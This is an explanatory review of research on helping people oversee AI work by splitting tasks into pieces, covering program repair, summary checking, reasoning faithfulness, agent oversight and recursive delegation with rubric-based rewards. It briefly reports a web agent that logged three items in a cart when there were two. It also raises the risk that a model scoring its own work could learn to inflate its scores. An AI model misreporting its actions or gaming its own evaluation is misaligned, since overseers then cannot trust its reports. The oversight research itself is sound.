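A breakdown's assistive value is the area under a graph of the program's test results over time. A breakdown scores well if people repair more of the program or repair it sooner. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start and the programmer has 30 minutes. If one breakdown lets the programmer fix everything by minute 10, its assistive value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. If another delays the fix until minute 25, its value is 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15. If the program never improves, the value is 0.4 × 30 = 12.

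To collect examples, the researchers had several models break up each program in five different ways. Programmers repaired the results and wrote down how each breakdown had helped or hindered them. The researchers then looked for pairs in which one version was much easier to repair than the other and the comments explained why. They used only five such pairs, which they put into GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 then worked in three steps:

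1. It criticized a first attempt at breaking up the program, predicting what would slow a person down.
2. It revised the breakdown to deal with the criticism.
3. It compared the revised versions and picked the one it expected to help most.

The system rejected any breakdown that gave different outputs from the original program on the tests, so people started with the same faults whichever version they received.

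### Thirty programmers and thirty broken programs

Thirty Python programmers spent a total of 177 hours on the study. Eleven were experts, including six medalists from national or international programming olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-difficulty problems on LeetCode, a practice site, but rarely the hard ones. The programmers worked on 30 contest problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve, and nobody repaired the same problem twice.

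| Group | Programs fully repaired, no breakdown | Programs fully repaired, GPT-4's learned breakdown | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% | 2.4 times |

With the breakdown, non-experts repaired 19 programs instead of 9, slightly more than the 17 that experts repaired without help. The speeds compare how long people took to reach the same test results. Non-experts needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to get the programs to pass an average of 68% of their tests. Nearly all the benefit came from the harder problems. The breakdown made little difference on problems that took non-experts less than 25 minutes.

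Some breakdowns made it easier to notice what a program had left out. In a problem about piles, GPT-4 gave two special cases their own functions, and people quickly realized that a third was missing. In a problem about doors, the functions showed that the program treated each door independently, although the problem connected them.

These are large gains, but the programmers had two advantages that people supervising a model often lack. They knew they were looking for a fault, because every program had one, and they could submit their code for testing as they worked. The study shows that a breakdown can help people find and fix a known fault, but not that they would have noticed it without being told to look. Wen and colleagues also left it to future work to study subtle errors that people tend to overlook. The reported times are hard to interpret because the instructions let people stop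 after 30 minutes, but the paper describes repairs that took over an hour.

The same breakdowns helped GPT-4 judge its own programs, raising its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems and from 26.7% to 62.5% on another. It was much less successful at repairing the programs. On the first set, the share that passed every test rose only from 18.3% to 21.7% after repair.

### Choosing a helpful breakdown

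Programmers were poor at predicting which breakdown would help them. Wen and colleagues showed them two versions of a program and asked which would be easier to repair. The majority choice of three programmers was right 49.5% of the time, about chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time, but it had the advantage of five example pairs in its instructions. Without them, it was right 66.7% of the time.

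Software engineers often measure a program's complexity by counting its branches and loops. Choosing the version with the lower count was right 48.4% of the time, which was no better than the programmers did.

The researchers also tried a breakdown based on this idea, which moved every branch and loop into its own function. On one set of problems, it produced 4.5 functions per program, compared with 3.1 for GPT-4's learned method, and its functions were simpler on average. But it didn't effectively help people repair the programs. Wen and colleagues also cite Charitsis and colleagues (2023), who found that novice programmers could make debugging harder by dividing their programs badly.

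Developers have to test a breakdown on people doing the actual work, because it can have small pieces and make a good first impression without helping. The training in this study aimed to produce breakdowns that help. Another reason Wen and colleagues split an existing program is that GPT-4 fully solved fewer problems when they asked it to write separate functions from the start (16.7% instead of 18.3%).

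### Judging a summary clause by clause

Summaries can't be checked by running tests, so the evidence on them is mostly about whether people agree when judging them. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) examined 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. They then compared two ways of judging 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, annotators rated the accuracy of the whole summary. In the other, they decided whether the source supported each clause, and the score was the share of supported clauses. Three people judged each summary under each method.

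The table gives the standard deviation of the annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. Lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Summaries | Rating the whole | Judging each clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Part of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. If two people disagree about one clause out of 25, their scores differ by four points out of 100, while a one-step disagreement on a five-point scale makes them differ by at least 20. Averaging across clauses also tends to cancel out random mistakes. For the stories, the ratings of whole summaries came from an earlier project with different annotators, which might also explain some of the improvement.

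Closer agreement doesn't prove that people are right. But both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, so judging clauses doesn't seem to have changed what people were measuring. It made the measurement more precise, so researchers can compare systems using fewer summaries.

Judging a summary clause by clause takes more work than judging it whole. Krishna and colleagues found that annotators could judge a random half of the clauses and still rank the summaries in much the same order as when judging every clause (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is identical), though the scores varied 30–40% more between annotators. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a more recent study of AI answers to clinical questions, reached a similar conclusion. Experts took an average of 239 seconds to rate a whole answer and 460 to rate six of its sentences one by one. Rating three sentences took about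 as long as rating the whole answer and gave results close to those from all six.

Sampling is less useful for repairing a particular answer, because if one of six sentences is wrong, checking three at random will miss it half the time.

The experts in *CQA-Eval* felt they could rate single sentences more accurately, but found the task harder when context mattered. Krishna and colleagues found much the same when they tried to save annotators from reading the whole source. They changed names or reversed the meaning in 50 clauses, mixed these with 50 correct ones, and highlighted source sentences that seemed relevant.

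| Highlighting | Correct verdicts | Typical time per clause | Typical time, first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Chosen by a program | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

The highlights saved time only at the beginning, before people knew the story well enough to manage without them. Even highlights picked by hand didn't make the verdicts more accurate, and nearly all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source. Dividing the summary helped much more than dividing the source.

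### What readers of whole novels noticed

Checking a summary of a novel is slow mainly because the checker has to read the book. *FABLES* avoided this by hiring 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, 26 books in all. Five models summarized each book by merging summaries of its parts, and GPT-4 split the results into 3,158 claims, each worded to make sense alone. A reader was paid $200 per book and spent about 11 hours labeling every claim in all five summaries, giving reasons and quotations. The readers also commented on each list of claims as a whole.

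Second readers, whom the researchers found for two of the books, gave the same label as the first readers to 91.3% of 115 claims. Most claims were true, however, so two people labeling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 77%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual readers were also consistent. In five books, 46 claims from the first summary reappeared in different words in the last one, and the readers gave all 46 the same label both times.

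The comments on the whole list brought out problems that the labels did not record:

| Model that wrote the summaries | Claims labeled faithful | Summaries criticized for omissions | Summaries criticized for the order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
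| Mixtral | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims, but readers complained about omissions much more often with GPT-4 Turbo. Mixtral, an openly available model, had the lowest share of faithful claims but drew no more complaints about omissions than GPT-4. The true rates of omission are probably higher, because readers wrote free-form comments and didn't list everything that was missing.

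Readers also complained that summaries gave too much space to minor events or confused a character with someone named in the acknowledgments. Only four or five of the 130 summaries had every claim labeled faithful (the paper gives both numbers).

Readers found some claims easy to judge but hard to support with a quotation. One could tell immediately whether a book dealt with the scars of colonialism, but had trouble finding a sentence to prove it. The researchers noticed that the quotations often wouldn't have been enough for someone who hadn't read the book. These readers judged the individual claims well because they knew the whole story, unlike the judges who saw only one step of an argument. Asking them about the whole list as well took little extra effort and showed what was missing from it.

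### Does the answer depend on the pieces?

Checking the pieces of an answer is useful only if the model relied on them. Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic tested whether splitting questions makes reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three methods:

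- In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning step by step and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one call.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes subquestions, and separate calls answer them without access to the original question. A final call receives the original question and all the answers.

For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks when each band formed. With factored decomposition, the call that answers "1996" for The Shins has no information about the comparison.

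Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so the researchers used indirect tests. They cut the written reasoning short after each step and recorded how often the model still gave the same answer. They also had the model insert a mistake into one step, continue from there, and answer again. If neither change affects the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on the written steps.

Two other tests added a misleading influence. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, choice A was the correct answer to every worked example in the instructions. The models almost never mentioned these influences in their reasoning, so a drop in accuracy means something other than the written steps affected the answer.

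| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one call | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to missing steps (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
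| Accuracy lost when every example had answer A | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | none (a gain of 2.1) |

Separate calls gave the most faithful reasoning on every measure, though the differences in the last row are small. Subquestions in a single call did better than chain of thought when the researchers planted mistakes, but worse when a user suggested a wrong answer. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers therefore isn't enough. Much of the benefit came from keeping the original question, and anything misleading in it, out of the calls that answered the subquestions. The final call still included the question, which may be why a wrong suggestion still did some damage.

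Answering the subquestions in separate calls was 4.2 percentage points less accurate than chain of thought. Without any reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of questions correctly after seeing worked examples, so separate calls kept only about a third of the improvement from reasoning. Some subquestions didn't make sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them.

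More faithful reasoning has another drawback. The tests measure faithfulness by how much the answer depends on the steps. When it does depend on them, a supervisor has good reason to check the steps, because correcting one can correct the answer. But a mistake the supervisor overlooks is also more likely to make the answer wrong. In the earlier model of error accumulation, this means the final step passes on a larger share of the errors it receives. Chain of thought was less vulnerable to planted mistakes because the model often reached the same answer anyway.

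Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They acknowledge that other models might behave differently and that training could reduce the loss of accuracy. Current models can answer many such questions without writing any steps, so the 2023 figures shouldn't be applied to them. No people checked the model's answers, so the study can't show whether more faithful steps help people catch more errors.

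### Trials with newer models

More recent trials did have people check a model's steps, with mixed results. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked explanations of school math problems written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Each explanation had four to seven steps, and most contained one of nine kinds of planted error. Each participant received ten explanations in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

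| Format | Errors detected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text divided into steps, with highlights | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines resembling computer code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| A diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Clearly separated steps helped people catch more errors in slightly less time, but the new formats also added a summary of the problem and colored its quantities, so the division into steps may not account for the whole gain. Only 50 of the 500 explanations in the pool had no errors, which makes the study a weak test of false alarms. The study also used short math problems, where everything a person needs to check a step is already on the screen.

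The results were less encouraging for AI agents that browse the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe three studies, with 12 people each, of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research. It displays its plan, a description of every action, and summaries of groups of actions.

In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once and often got wrong results. Working with the agent, they failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. In most of the wrong appetizer lists, the agent had never scrolled down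 to a relevant section of the page. A person could have approved every action in the log without learning about that section.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

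The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than they were without the interface. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The higher confidence is still a concern because people who feel sure of an answer are less likely to check it again.

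These results don't contradict the programming study. Wen and colleagues gave people tests that exposed bad repairs, which limited the harm from misplaced confidence. Magentic-UI users had no such tests. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also compared different ways of presenting an agent's steps, so their study can't show how people would have done without any steps. None of these trials repeated the programming study with a stronger model.

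Expertise may not solve the problem either. In *DeepFact* (2026), specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked single claims from AI-written research reports. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests for which the researchers already knew the answers. The paper presents the results as evidence that expert verification is unreliable, even though the reports had already been split into claims for the specialists.

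Ordinary users may check a model's work less carefully than annotators who are paid to check every piece. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reviews several studies of how people supervise agents. In one, 17 developers said in interviews that they spot-checked the work and relied on rules of thumb instead of reviewing all of it. In another, researchers observed four software engineers, who became less attentive as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced.

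## What changes when the model chooses the pieces itself?

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built a book summarizer that cut every novel by length, and they left open whether a model could learn to choose better pieces. Researchers have since built systems in which the model decides whether to split a task, where to split it, and what to ask for in each part. These systems can find divisions that a length rule would miss, but they can also fail by choosing the wrong pieces, even when they do every piece well.

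### Splitting only after a failure

One early approach split a task only when the model failed at it. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 on household tasks in a text game, purchases on a simulated shopping site, and a crafting game in which some ingredients have to be crafted first.

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. The model first attempts the whole task. If it reports failure, another call to the model writes a plan, usually of three to five steps. Each step then goes through the same procedure, up to a maximum depth. The plan joins steps with "and" when all of them must succeed and with "or" when they are alternatives, so a search for the mug can try the countertop and then the cabinet.

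| Method | Household tasks | Shopping | Crafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act step by step, with no separate plan | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan once, then carry out the plan | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
| Split only after a failure | 71.6% | 44% | 52% |

A fixed plan can fail because one step turns out to be too hard, and that step is hard to predict. If the task involves finding a mug, for example, the mug might be on the first countertop or in the last cabinet. Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, since a version that only retried the whole task scored 47.8%, 30% and 15%.

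The method depends on the model recognizing its own failures, because a step that the model wrongly reports as finished never gets split. Prasad and colleagues found that the model's reports closely matched the true outcomes. Failures are easier to recognize in a game, which responds to every action, than in a literature review.

### Treating a long input as data

In December 2025, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, introduced a system that gives the model control over how to divide its input. A model normally receives the whole input at once. Here, it works on the input by writing code:

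1. The program stores the input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model how long the input is, shows it the opening characters, and explains how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and cut it up.
3. The code can call a model on any part and store the answer in another variable.
4. The program runs the code and shows the model only a short extract of what it printed.
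5. The model writes more code until it has a final answer.

Suppose the input is a list of 5,000 questions and the task is to count those about places. The model can write a short loop that sends each question to a separate call, collects a "yes" or "no", and adds up the answers. Writing out 5,000 requests one by one would be impractical. Having code do the adding also avoids the copying mistakes that Llama 3 70B made when it merged long strings of letters.

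Zhang and colleagues compared this system with GPT-5 reading the input in a single pass and with other ways of handling long inputs. The system used GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls beneath it. At recursion depth 1, the top model can call ordinary models. At greater depths, those models can write code and make their own calls.

| Method | Questions about code | Research questions over 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
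|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarizing the input whenever it gets too long | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive system, no further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive system, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

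The zero for research questions means only that the documents, at 6 to 11 million tokens, exceeded GPT-5's limit of 272,000. OOLONG is a fairer comparison because its inputs of 131,000 tokens fit. Its questions require the model to categorize nearly every entry in a long list and combine the results. Depth 1 raised the score from 44 to 56, a modest gain on 50 questions. In OOLONG-Pairs, the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. The single pass failed almost completely, even with inputs of only 32,000 tokens.

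Much of the benefit came from storing the input as data. On the code and research questions, the system did nearly as well without further calls, and OpenCode did slightly better than depth 1. Further calls helped most when nearly every line needed a judgment. Without them, the model tended to search for keywords instead.

The recursive system cost an average of $0.43 per OOLONG question at depth 1, compared with $0.14 for a single pass. Its typical run was cheaper than a single pass, but a few long, unsuccessful runs raised the average.

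### A bad first split, and how models recover

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the first split matters by changing the worked examples in the system's instructions and recording how GPT-5 first divided each OOLONG task. Examples improved both the first split and the final score, even when they came from unrelated tasks. The model often recovered from a bad first split because it could look at what its code had produced and try something else, but the first split was still important for overall performance.

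A test with GPT-5.2 shows that people can still improve the model's choice of pieces. The test used hard reasoning problems, each made up of connected subproblems. The model solved 38.7% of them by itself and 50.6% with the recursive system. The gains came mainly from logic and chess, while the recursive system lowered the model's score from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, the scores rose to 32% in mathematics, 46% in computer science and 65.6% overall. The model therefore seems to have been able to solve many of the pieces once it had chosen suitable ones.

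Whether deeper recursion helps also depends on the model. GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58 to 76 as the depth increased from 1 to 3. Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model, scored 48 on OOLONG at depth 1, 26 at depth 2 and 32 at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to Qwen3-Coder's frequent coding mistakes. At greater depths the lower calls also write code, so a run has more chances to fail.

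A small independent test, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), found less favorable results with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Both models were right every time on a simple search for one phrase in a long text when they worked without the system. Using it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, and raised its average time from 3.6 seconds to 344.5 at depth 2. In one failed run, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text and listed those of nuclear physics instead of searching for them.

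On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without the system, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek went from 0% to 42.1% at depth 1, but Wang found that it had originally worked out the answers and scored zero because it gave them in the wrong format, so the increase is not evidence that splitting helped it reason. Each test used only 20 questions and one run, so small differences are unreliable. The fall in Kimi K2's score is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that a model already good at long inputs can lose accuracy when it has to work through code.

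### Rewarding good delegation

These systems mostly used models that had no special training in delegating work. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to do every job in the tree. Each copy of the model, called an agent, can do its task directly or pass parts of it to new copies. Reinforcement learning gives every agent this reward:

reward = own success + λ × average success of its direct subtasks

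With λ at 0.4, if an agent succeeds and so do two of its three subtasks, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. The bonus uses the subtasks' average success so that the agent can't increase it just by creating more subtasks. The parent gets credit for giving its children work they can complete, whereas in OpenAI's book project no reward passed between tasks.

Gandhi and colleagues report that their agents could solve much harder tasks than those they had trained on, delegating up to ten levels deep. When subtasks could run at the same time, the agents finished up to 2.5 times as fast as a single agent. But computing the reward requires judging every subtask. A program could do this in a crafting game, while for questions about long transcripts the researchers used another model.

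The bonus also depends only on whether the subtasks succeeded, which is a problem if they were the wrong ones. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues tried to improve both the verdicts and the choice of subtasks.

### Writing the criteria before the work begins

In this method, an agent that delegates a subtask also writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The program fixes the rubric before the child starts, so the parent can't adjust the criteria to suit the result. Afterward, another call to the same model applies them:

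score = completed × sum of (weight × mark for each criterion)

"Completed" is 1 if the child finished the subtask and 0 otherwise. In an invented example, a parent asks for four planks and gives a weight of 0.7 to having the right planks and 0.3 to not wasting wood. A child that makes the planks but gets half marks for waste scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. This score becomes the child's reward, while the agent at the top gets a reward based on the actual outcome of the whole task.

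An untrained model may write criteria that have little to do with success. To train this skill, the program runs the same subtask several times from the same starting point. A program or an outside model decides which attempts succeeded. The training then compares each successful attempt with each failed one:

loss = max(0, margin − score of the success + score of the failure)

Suppose the margin is 0.2, and a success scores 0.7 on the rubric while a failure scores 0.6. The gap is 0.1 short of the margin, so the loss is 0.1 and training changes how the model writes criteria. If the failure had scored 0.4, the loss would be zero. Lyu and colleagues didn't use the success of the whole task as a reward for the criteria, because the same model writes the criteria and does the work. With that reward, it might have learned to give itself higher scores without doing better work.

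A separate reward is for the split itself:

reward for a delegation = outcome of the whole task × leaves beneath it / all leaves in the tree

A delegation that leads to three of a successful tree's eight leaves gets 0.375. In a failed tree, every delegation gets zero. This encourages the model to delegate substantial parts of the work, but it counts all leaves equally, so a delegation can get more by producing extra leaves, even unnecessary ones.

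### What the criteria added

Lyu and colleagues tested the method with a model of 4 billion parameters on a crafting game and on a set of text-based tasks that require agents to coordinate. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, allowed to delegate | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Trained model, working alone | 33.1% | 38.9% |
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
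| Scores from untrained criteria | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Scores from trained criteria | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Trained criteria and a reward for the split | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Untrained criteria helped slightly with crafting but not with coordination. Training the criteria clearly improved results on the coordination tasks, where no simple program could check each subtask. The reward for splitting raised the coordination score by nearly five more points but slightly lowered the crafting score. It helped most on the hardest coordination tasks, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly when a task's subtasks depend on one another. Adding it to Recursive Agent Optimization without the rubric scores made almost no difference on either benchmark.

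The method also called an outside judge less often, about 36,000 times during training on the coordination tasks instead of 148,000. The judge was still necessary because the model learned which criteria to write from the judge's verdicts.

After training, the rubric could also be used to choose between two attempts at each subtask. This raised the coordination score from 65.1% to 67.5%, but repeated runs without selection varied by about 3.5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Even the full method solved only 22.9% of the hardest coordination tasks and 6.1% of the hardest crafting tasks. Both benchmarks are artificial, and a program can check whether each whole task succeeded, a check that training on open-ended research would lack.

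### When is splitting worth the cost?

Many tasks may not need a tree. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) compared several methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Step-by-step reasoning uses one call. Plan-and-execute uses one call to list subtasks and further calls to do them in order. A third method makes a branching plan, so that a subtask receives only the earlier answers it depends on. The table gives each method's score, followed by its average token use.

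| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | Plan-and-execute | Branching plan | Method chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school math | 93.17 (396) | 92.34 (2,443) | 90.67 (1,943) | 93.56 (517) |
| MATH, competition problems | 50.73 (890) | 52.09 (10,521) | 48.06 (4,330) | 52.39 (2,560) |
| HumanEval, short programs | 86.26 (725) | 83.21 (7,887) | 83.97 (3,857) | 88.55 (846) |
| Creative writing with five trivia questions | 49.80 (591) | 62.80 (8,630) | 64.60 (3,432) | 59.20 (2,903) |
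| HotpotQA, questions needing several documents | 63.00 (1,467) | 63.22 (8,255) | 65.52 (6,600) | 65.26 (1,640) |

On GSM8K, plan-and-execute used six times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning and was slightly less accurate. On the competition problems, it gained less than a point and a half while using nearly 12 times as many tokens. Splitting clearly helped only in creative writing, where a branching plan added almost 15 points.

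In that task, the model writes a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions, and the score is the share of correct answers the story includes. The questions don't depend on one another, so they suit separate calls. The higher score mainly reflects more correct trivia answers. In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated writing from branching plans 8.5 out of 10, slightly above the 8.2 it gave writing from step-by-step reasoning.

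For the last column, GPT-4o-mini read each task and picked a method. After an attempt, it rated its confidence in the answer and tried another method if the rating was below 0.7. About 85% of the final answers came from methods that use a single call. On HotpotQA, this approach kept nearly all the benefit of a branching plan while using a quarter of the tokens. In creative writing, where splitting helped most, it scored five points below the branching plan and used only about 15% fewer tokens.

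Liu and colleagues also varied the sizes of the models that planned and did the work on competition math. Using a larger model for the subtasks helped much more than using a larger one to plan them. Splitting the problems helped little in competition math, so a better planner could not improve the results much. The first split matters more in OOLONG because a poor division of the input can leave entries uncounted.

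Newer models can answer many of these questions more reliably by themselves, so the scores are out of date. The comparison of overhead still matters, because every split adds calls and gives the model another chance to combine answers badly. The case for splitting is stronger when a task consists of many independent judgments, or when the input is longer than the model can handle well. Voting on each step can make a tree more reliable, but it adds more calls.

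### Where do people remain?

The tests of these systems used prepared answers, programs and judge models to determine whether the work had succeeded. Open-ended work has no answer key, so someone first has to decide what a good result would include. Two benchmarks from 2025 do this by splitting the grading into a tree, without restricting how the AI system does the work.

The first, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The second, *Mind2Web 2* (2025), has 130 tasks that require long searches of the web. In both, the leaves of the grading tree are small requirements that an answer either meets or doesn't. People and models divide the work differently than in the tree-shaped agents:

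| Work | What people did | What models did |
|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | Wrote the criteria with the papers' authors, and graded attempts at five papers to test the model grader | Graded every leaf of the agents' attempts |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Wrote the tasks, corrected the criteria, and re-graded 720 leaves to test the model grader | Drafted the criteria and graded every leaf |
| Lyu and colleagues | Set up the training, but wrote no criteria for individual subtasks | Wrote the criteria and scored the subtasks |

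### Grading a replication in 8,316 pieces

Starace and colleagues spent several weeks writing each paper's grading tree with one of the paper's authors. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. A leaf might be the requirement that the code trains a certain model with the right settings, that this code ran, or that the results match the paper's. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, an average of about 416 per paper. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, with weights people set by importance.

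The splitting made each judgment manageable, but an expert still needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so a model graded the agents' work one leaf at a time. It received the paper, the entire tree, the requirement being graded, and the ten files it had ranked as most relevant. It had more context than the judges in Ought's experiment with movie reviews, but it could still miss the evidence if it ranked the wrong files highest, much as Ought's early programs for reading medical trials could.

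The researchers tested the grader by comparing its verdicts with their own hand grading of partial replications of five papers. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with people on about 83% of leaves and had an F1 score of 0.83, at a cost of $66 per paper. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper. Random guessing scored 0.49. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is less accurate than an expert.

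Grading mistakes at the leaves don't necessarily cancel out in the average. Suppose an attempt meets 20% of its equally weighted requirements, and the grader misjudges 17% of the met requirements and 17% of the unmet ones. It would pass 83% of the met requirements and 17% of the unmet ones, for a score of about 30% instead of 20%. The actual grader can't have made mistakes at that rate on every attempt, since three of the agents averaged scores below 5%. But we can't tell from a single accuracy figure how far off a particular agent's score is.

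### A person checks 720 leaves

Models did more of the preparation for *Mind2Web 2*. People wrote and tested the tasks, a model drafted a grading program for each one, and people corrected the drafts in two stages. The trees average 50 parts, and the largest has 603. Some requirements are critical, which changes how the scores combine:

score = 0 if any critical part falls short; otherwise, the average of the other parts

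If all the parts are critical, the score is 1 only when every part passes. In other cases, only some parts are critical. A user might ask for five pieces of furniture within a budget, with only the budget being critical. An answer with four suitable pieces then gets 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. A plain average would give partial credit even to a list that exceeds the budget.

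The model o4-mini extracts the statements from each answer and checks them, including whether the cited web pages support them. To test these verdicts, a person who knew the tasks well examined 15 of the grading trees and the grades for two answers to each task. The person accepted all 15, with minor suggestions about two, and then judged 720 leaves independently.

The person and the model disagreed on 35 leaves. An experienced developer of the grading programs reviewed these and discussed them with the person:

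| Cause of the disagreement | Leaves |
|---|---|
| The person made a mistake | 27 |
| The model judged too strictly or too leniently | 3 |
| The grading program couldn't reach text hidden in a collapsed part of a web page | 4 |
| Two cited sources gave different years | 1 |

*Mind2Web 2* reports that 99.03% of the automatic verdicts were correct. By the same count, the human checker was wrong on nearly 4% of the leaves, even though the questions were small and well defined. The answers were long, and checking them took sustained attention.

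The 99% figure is probably too high, because the developer reviewed only the disagreements. If the person and the model both accepted the same false statement, nobody looked at it again. Elicit's manual check of claims had a similar weakness. The developer also had experience building the system being tested, and the sample left out answers that failed completely.

Because some requirements are critical, the seven mistakes could have given the wrong score to as many as seven of the 30 answers. Accuracy was still much higher than for the paper replications, perhaps because it is easier to check whether a web page lists a certain price than whether thousands of lines of code implement a method correctly.
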